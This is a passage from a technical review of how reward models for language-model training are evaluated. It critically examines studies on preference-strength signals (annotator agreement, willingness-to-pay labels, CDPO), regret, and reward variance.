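Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals by training reward models on each. They removed comparisons with texts longer than 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which left 9,846, and set aside 2,000 of these for testing. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, they drew one of the four annotations at random for each training comparison. They ignored ties, which make up about a quarter of the annotations. They based the reward models on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated everything 30 times with different random splits.

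| Training method | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| ResponseRank with agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| ResponseRank with stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| ResponseRank with random rankings | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank with response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |

The 95% confidence intervals for RewardBench 2 are between ±0.9 and ±2.0 points. Agreement is clearly better than Bradley–Terry and matches its final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. The gain from stated strength is not statistically significant. One reason may be that annotators chose "slight" more often than "clear", so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label and showed only which response was preferred.

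Response time does no better than random rankings, as expected from its tiny correlation with consensus. Both do worse than ignoring preference strength, because ResponseRank fits the ranking whether or not it contains information. Agreement also stops helping when it is noisy enough. Shuffling half of the agreement values brought performance below the Bradley–Terry baseline, although performance dropped much less when each ranking contained only two comparisons.

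Unlike the other signals, agreement draws on all four annotations, whereas Bradley–Terry training uses only one. To test whether this extra information alone explains the gain, the researchers added it to the Bradley–Terry loss by setting the target probability for the chosen answer to 0.5 + agreement/2. An agreement of 0.5, for example, becomes a target of 75%. The change raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The information therefore seems more useful for ranking than for setting target probabilities. One possible reason is that an agreement of 1 becomes a target of 100%, which no finite reward gap can reach.

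Part of the benefit on MultiPref may come from less overfitting. Random rankings contain no information about strength, yet they beat Bradley–Terry on the held-out MultiPref comparisons, 72.2% to 70.9%. Stopping Bradley–Terry training after two passes through the data instead of three gives 74.2%. Models trained with agreement reach 75.4% using half of the training data, so they keep some advantage over stopping early. On RewardBench 2, random rankings hurt and two passes are no better than three, so less overfitting can't explain the gain from agreement there.

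All these outcomes are forms of accuracy. The paper reports PDC for its simulations, where the true utilities are available, but not for these models. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing preference size, because it rewards wide margins as well as the right order. Agreement helps more there than in most other categories, which Kaufmann and colleagues see as a sign of better calibration, but better ordering alone could also have raised the score.

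A rank check on 2,000 held-out comparisons should reveal even a small difference between training methods, because Kendall's coefficient for a shuffled signal would have a standard deviation of about 0.015. Agreement would be an unfair test of a model that had agreement as its training target. Testing that model on stated strength would only partly solve the problem, since the agreement formula includes the stated strengths.

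### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers, for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. This reportedly took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 of these judgements, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, and from an older Anthropic dataset.

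Unlike grades such as "better" and "much better", payments could in principle test the proportions of a reward model's gaps as well as their order. If every dollar has the same value, as the paper assumes, an improvement worth $5 is worth exactly five improvements worth $1, even when the improvements are on different prompts.

The data fall short of this ideal. Nobody paid real money, although the researchers cite a review of experiments that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. Some labellers' answers are not in dollars. The researchers also tried setting the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it, and they included both kinds of answer in the dataset. To make labellers comparable, they propose dividing each person's values by that person's standard deviation, which assumes that everyone cares about answer quality to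 the same extent overall.

Only one labeller judged each comparison in the training data, so the data doesn't show whether another person would have named a similar price. On a small separate set, the labellers' "congruence" was about 67%. If this is the share of comparisons on which two labellers preferred the same answer, it is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Labellers also received bonuses for congruence, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

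Whitfill and Slocum check the labels in three ways. First, they look at the distribution of payments over the whole dataset. It has a single peak and few extreme values, which they take as a sign that combining data from different labellers caused no serious problems. It is also more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. They argue this is evidence against Bradley–Terry, which they believe implies a logistic distribution.

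That argument is weak because Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve to turn each pair's gap into a choice probability, but doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs. Every pair in a dataset could have a gap of either 1 or 3, and people could still choose between the answers exactly as the formula predicts. Testing the logistic curve would require comparing payments with choice frequencies for the same pairs.

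The next check uses two examples, one drawn at random from the high payments and one from the low. The high one, 6.34, is for a question about data structures, where the worse answer consists only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The low one, 0.13, is for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which is more formal and informative. Both values seem sensible. But the difference that matters more is also easier to see, so ranking the two comparisons by how strongly four annotators agreed would probably have given the same order.

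The last check comes closest to testing whether a model learns the size of preferences. The researchers trained one language model on choices with direct preference optimisation and another on payments with a version of the same method. Each trained model implies a reward for every answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. The gap for a pair is the difference between its two answers' rewards. On held-out comparisons, the average squared difference between gaps and payments was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments than for the model trained on choices.

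Squared error depends on scale, so it matters whether the two sets of gaps were in comparable units. The paper describes adjusting the payments before training so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley–Terry models. It doesn't report rescaling the choice-trained model's gaps to fit the payments before computing the error.

This could matter a great deal. Suppose both models' gaps have a correlation of 0.6 with the payments, so they contain equally good information, and measure everything in units where payments have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0. The average squared error of gaps with standard deviation s is then

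1 + s² − 2 × 0.6 × s.

A model trained to minimise this error learns to shrink its gaps to s = 0.6, which gives an error of 0.64, but training on choices does not favour this shrinkage.

| Spread of the choice-trained gaps (s) | Its error | Advantage of the payment-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 56% |

If the choice-trained gaps were 1.5 times as spread out as the payments, the difference in scale alone would produce the reported advantage. A model that gave every pair a gap of 0 would have an error of 1, lower than the choice-trained model's.

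But scale can't explain the whole reduction if the adjustment before training also equalised the spreads on the held-out data. With s = 1 and equally informative gaps, the payment-trained model's advantage is at most 50% for any non-negative correlation. A reduction of 55.92% would then mean that its gaps follow the payments more closely. A correlation, the error after the best rescaling, or the rank check with a separate stratum for each labeller and each way of asking would show whether they do.

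The test favours the payment-trained model, which learned from the same kind of data that the test uses and may also have learned the habits of the same five labellers. A better correlation for that model would show that a model can learn a pattern from payments that it can't fully learn from choices, but not whether that pattern is the importance of an improvement.

### Which signal is preference strength?

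Kaufmann and colleagues treat consensus as a proxy for true preference strength because training on it worked. But it may have worked because agreement identifies reliable labels. If all four annotators prefer the same answer, the single choice drawn for training is almost certainly the one that others would make. If they are split evenly, either answer is equally likely to be drawn. A method that requires larger gaps for unanimous comparisons gives more weight to reliable labels, which could improve accuracy even if agreement were unrelated to how strongly people prefer an answer. The paper mentions that strength signals may emphasise confident preferences and play down noisy ones.

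Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often labellers choose an answer reflects how obvious an improvement is, not how much it matters. Payments are meant to measure how much it matters, but a labeller who doesn't notice an error won't pay to remove it. A labeller may also offer little for an answer that would matter a lot to someone else, such as advice about a disease the labeller doesn't have.

If several signals are available for the same comparisons, the correlations between them can help show how noisy each one is. Suppose agreement correlates with payments at 0.42 and with stated strength at 0.35, and payments correlate with stated strength at 0.30. If the signals' errors are independent and all three reflect one underlying quantity, agreement must correlate with that quantity at √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30), or 0.7. The corresponding values are 0.6 for payments and 0.5 for stated strength.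 A researcher could then correct a reward model's result for the noise in the signal. But the calculation doesn't identify the underlying quantity, which might be how obvious an improvement is rather than how strongly people prefer it.

Planting known flaws in otherwise good answers would separate obviousness from importance. The table shows the expected results if the critics are right that agreement depends on how obvious a flaw is and payments depend on how important it is.

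| Flaw in the worse answer | Agreement | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious and trivial, such as a misspelled heading | High | Low |
| Obvious and serious, such as an error message instead of an answer | High | High |
| Hidden and trivial, such as a wrong middle initial | Low | Low |
| Hidden and serious, such as a wrong dose | Low | High only from labellers who notice it |

The misspelled heading is the most useful case. Annotators should be nearly unanimous about it but willing to pay little to correct it, so a reward model with a large gap there has learned what people notice rather than how much they care. A wrong dose tests the labellers as much as the model, because they may overlook it, and an expert may have to judge how much it matters. If annotators do overlook the dose, their agreement is the wrong measure for a developer deciding how many misspelled headings one wrong dose is worth,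 however precisely a reward model matches it.

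## Whether better sizes lead to better decisions

Developers use reward models to train policies, so a useful measure of a reward model should predict how good those policies turn out to be. The usual yardstick is regret: the true reward that a developer loses by training on the reward model instead of on the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* defines it for policies that stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. If J(π) is the average true reward of policy π, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach within that limit, then

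regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min).

Nobody can search through every possible policy, so the researchers estimate how much of the achievable gain a policy keeps:

share kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the reward model, and π\* is a policy trained on the true reward with the same settings. A share of 1 means that π does as well as π\*, and a share of 0 means that training on the reward model brought no improvement.

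In the running example with β = 2, the policy trained on model B's scores achieves (5.27 − 3.25)/(9.70 − 3.25), or 31%, of the possible gain. The policy trained on model E's scores achieves 40%, and the one trained on model D's achieves nearly 100%. PDC correctly puts D (0.98) far above the other two, but it wrongly ranks B (0.59) above E (−0.08), which leads to the better policy.

### Which measures tracked regret

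To study regret, the researchers needed a true reward they could query. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised policies on 2,733 prompts using best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

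Accuracy only loosely predicted the share kept, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

The researchers then compared several measures on test sets with five answers per prompt. The best-of-5 measure is the fraction of the possible improvement over the average answer gained by picking the answer that the reward model scores highest. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the share kept.

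| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation of scores | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the gaps between scores and Spearman's uses only the order of the scores, yet they predicted regret equally well. This is weak evidence that sizes don't matter much, because the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of size. Flipping labels at random damages order and size together, so it is unlikely to produce reward models like B and E, which have the right order and the wrong sizes. The researchers also computed Pearson's correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results, which discards any information about which prompts matter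 more. Neither training method depends much on sizes, since best-of-N and PPO without a penalty both favor the top-scoring answer.

Calibration error did badly for a different reason. Doubling all scores changes the calibration error but not the answer that best-of-N selects. The calculation also seems to treat the reference model's order as free of noise. An exact copy of the reference would then get every comparison right, including those with a gap of 1, where the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 73% accuracy. Its calibration error on those comparisons would be 27 percentage points, even though its scores match the reference exactly.

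A penalty makes sizes more important, and the researchers repeated the PPO experiment with penalties, but only for accuracy. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.50 with a weight of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. The researchers suggest that a moderate penalty makes training more stable and therefore easier to predict. However, the main experiment found 0.61 with the same reward models and no penalty, so much of this variation may be chance.

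Suppose, as an ideal case, that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of an apparent improvement is real. At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in the model's score is a gain in true reward. The share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and to 90% at 90% accuracy.

The actual reward models didn't all follow this curve. As optimisation went further, the true reward hardly fell with one reference model, but with another it fell for nearly all the imperfect copies, even where accuracy was similar. This may be because errors concentrated among the answers a policy moves toward do more harm than errors spread evenly, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. The most predictive test pairs compared a high-ranking answer with a middling one for PPO,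 which optimises more aggressively, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Regret also depends on how far training gets before a developer stops it. Razin and colleagues study this using reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy, so it measures the size of the model's gaps but doesn't compare them with the true gaps.

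To see why a low variance slows training, consider a simple policy that stores one adjustable number for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Raising the number for answer y changes the average reward at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give score close to r̄, every one of these slopes is close to zero. Answers with very different scores don't help if the policy hardly ever gives them, because π(y) is then tiny.

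For language models that generate an answer token by token, the theorem gives a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward, true or predicted, by a given amount. This limit is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so it is ten times longer if the variance is a thousand times smaller. The proof also shows that the slopes can't steepen quickly, because a low variance makes the higher derivatives small too. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training only approximates.

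Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model with almost no accuracy can train the simple policy quickly. Such a model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others and puts the rest in the wrong order. The policy soon learns to give the good answer, so the other mistakes hardly matter. The result applies to early training, before the policy has time to exploit the reward model's errors.

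In the running example, if all four answers start at 25%, the true reward initially rises at a speed proportional to the covariance between the true utilities and the model's scores. The next table gives this speed relative to training on the true utilities, first for the original scores and then for scores rescaled to the same variance. The paper doesn't make this calculation.

| | Reward variance | Initial speed | Initial speed after rescaling |
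|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 62.8 | 200% | 100% |
| Model B | 1.25 | 25% | 88% |
| Model C | 15.7 | −100% | −100% |
| Model D | 15.7 | 98% | 98% |
| Model E | 15.7 | 61% | 61% |

Models C, D and E have the same reward variance as the true utilities, although C reverses every preference and E puts its large gap in the wrong place, so variance alone can't show whether the gaps are right. After rescaling, the initial speed equals the ordinary correlation between scores, which depends on both order and size.

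Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. The compared answers came from the policy itself for some prompts and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, for the rest. They also made a "flattened" reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring variance.

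| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers for 100% of prompts | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| For 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| For 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| For 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| For 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy on each reward with a policy-gradient method called RLOO, for six passes through the prompts and with three runs per reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The flattened reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less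 accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters separately comes mainly from the flattened model, which orders answers perfectly but has small gaps between their scores. Accuracy can't detect this problem, and PDC might not either. If the researchers shrank every gap by the same factor, PDC would still be 1.

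A second experiment shows that large gaps aren't enough. It used four published reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several language models. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but the true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was too inaccurate. No single reward model was best for every language model. Reward variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't measure it.

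### When scale can be ignored

These results raise an objection to PDC. Multiplying all rewards by 0.1 leaves accuracy and PDC unchanged but reduces reward variance by a factor of 100. In the running example, if the rewards were the true utilities multiplied by 0.1 and β stayed at 2, the best policy would give d 34% of the time instead of 96.5%, and its average true utility would be 4.11 instead of 9.70.

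A defender of PDC can reply that developers can adjust for scale in training. As with model A's doubled scores, the best policy stays the same if the developer rescales β by the same factor as the rewards. The gradients are then a tenth as large, but a learning rate ten times higher compensates. Common optimisers such as Adam already adjust their steps to the recent size of the gradients. Developers can also normalise the rewards beforehand, as Razin and colleagues did.

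This reply works if the rewards are off by the same factor everywhere. It also nearly works for model B on a single prompt. With β lowered to 0.32, B's policy moves as far from the starting policy as the policy trained on the true utilities does (a KL divergence of 1.2 for both), and it achieves 99% of the possible gain. Most of B's regret on this prompt therefore came from the scale of its rewards.

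Rescaling helps less when there are several prompts. The table adds the second prompt from the earlier example, where model B's scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 match the answers' true values, and shows the share of the total gain that B's policy keeps.

| | β = 2 | β lowered until the total KL divergence matches |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt only | 31% | 99% |
| Both prompts | 37% | 84% |

No single β is best for both prompts, so the remaining loss of 16% comes from errors in the relative sizes of the gaps. These errors don't affect accuracy, which is 100% on both prompts, but they would affect a PDC that pools the gaps from both.

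Some forms of normalisation remove the information that PDC is supposed to measure. The training method GRPO, in its original form, divides the rewards of the answers sampled for each prompt by their standard deviation. Suppose it samples two answers to a medical prompt whose rewards differ by 100, and two answers to a stylistic prompt whose rewards differ by 0.2. After normalisation, both differences are exactly 2. In this case, a reward model with the right relative sizes has no advantage over one that only gets the order right.

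Scaling up the rewards also fails to help when a reward model barely distinguishes the answers the policy tends to give. Policies learn from a limited number of sampled answers, so their gradients contain random noise, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that larger rewards didn't change their results. They suggest training reward models to put wider margins between answers, or sampling more answers per prompt. They don't discuss the risk that the margins become wider than the true differences, which would distort the trade-offs between prompts.

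### Control tasks

Kaufmann and colleagues compared policies trained on two kinds of reward model in four simulated control tasks. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, the policy learns to move a simulated body, and in merge it learns to drive a car on a highway where other vehicles join the traffic. For each task, the researchers generated 5,000 comparisons from the true rewards, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with ResponseRank. They then trained policies on each model and scored the policies by the true rewards, with five runs per configuration.

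The researchers used the true difference in return as the strength signal. This is a best case for ResponseRank because the signal has no noise and is comparable across the whole dataset. The researchers didn't need to group comparisons by annotator, so they ranked them within random groups of 16.

ResponseRank generally improved both the reward models' accuracy and the policies. But Kaufmann and colleagues describe these experiments as small and note that the differences often fall within the confidence intervals. With five runs per method, a difference in average performance has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so smaller benefits could easily go undetected. A few lucky runs could also make a method look better than it is.

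Sizes could well matter in these tasks, since policies are trained to maximize the sum of rewards over many steps. But ResponseRank also improved accuracy, so even a clear improvement in the policies might have come from a better order rather than better sizes. Separating the two effects would require reward models with equal accuracy but different PDCs, and enough runs to detect a modest difference between their policies.

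### Fine-tuning on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum directly tested how strength labels affect language models. They compared DPO with cardinal DPO (CDPO), their variant that trains on payments. DPO uses the logistic loss from the Bradley–Terry model, while CDPO minimises the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the stated payment for the better answer.

The first of three experiments tests whether payments help with trade-offs between prompts. Two language models gave different answers to only three prompts, so labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. They also chose the better answer to each prompt and stated how much they would pay for it. DPO and CDPO then each adjusted a single number, the weight of one model in a blend of the two. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred overall, or if the labeller was indifferent.

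CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeller was indifferent in 12 of these, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36 and DPO in 4.

This is the paper's best evidence that the size of preferences matters. Both methods used the same prompts, answers and labellers, and the outcome was which model the labellers preferred. But the researchers tried several versions of the set-up in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which can exaggerate an effect. Labellers who had just put a price on three improvements may also have added up those prices when they compared the models. The experiment also had only three prompts and one adjustable number, which makes it far simpler than ordinary fine-tuning.

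The second experiment used ordinary fine-tuning with simulated preferences. A reward model served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. CDPO received the exact gap between the two answers' rewards, while DPO received only the sign of that gap. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, for one pass over the data with each method. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average true reward, and it was further ahead after 2,000 steps than DPO was after 14,000. On 1,000 validation pairs, the methods did about equally well where the true gap was small, and CDPO did better where it was large.

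The comparison favours CDPO in two ways. Its labels contain the exact quantity that the researchers later use to judge the policies. DPO's labels contain no noise, so DPO can't learn about size from how often each response is chosen, as it normally could. The result shows that accurate numbers help much more than signs, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning sizes, because numbers can also help a model learn the right order. CDPO did order more of the pairs with large gaps correctly.

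The third experiment repeated the fine-tuning with the real payments from CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out comparisons in which the trained model's implicit reward favoured the answer the labeller preferred. A second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
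|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO gets more of the important comparisons right, but not more comparisons overall. One would expect this if the sizes of the payments guided the trade-offs. If richer labels alone explained the improvement, unweighted accuracy should have risen too.

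The differences are small, though, and the paper gives no significance tests for this experiment. Both methods score close to 50% on the unweighted measure, which is what guessing would achieve. The percentages for style equal 6/9 and 5/9, so they may come from very few comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CDPO's win rate was 55% higher in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points higher in absolute terms. If the test used 500 prompts, as the original version of Arena-Hard does, and the two results were independent, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. Scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, differed by at most 0.4 points.

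The results also depend heavily on β:

| β | Unweighted, DPO | Unweighted, CDPO | Weighted by payment, DPO | Weighted by payment, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO does better on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, which Whitfill and Slocum see as a sign of robustness. But its lead varies from 4 to 28 points, and at β = 0.25 both methods do much worse than guessing. At β = 0.01, CDPO also has a large lead on the unweighted measure, so its benefit at that setting isn't limited to important comparisons.

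CDPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its labels, so some of its advantage may come from using squared error. Two more training runs could separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the payment sizes. One would use the squared loss but set every payment to the same amount, keeping only its sign. The other would shuffle the amounts among each labeller's comparisons while leaving the preferred answers unchanged. If CDPO with the real payments beat both, its lead over them would be due to the payment sizes.
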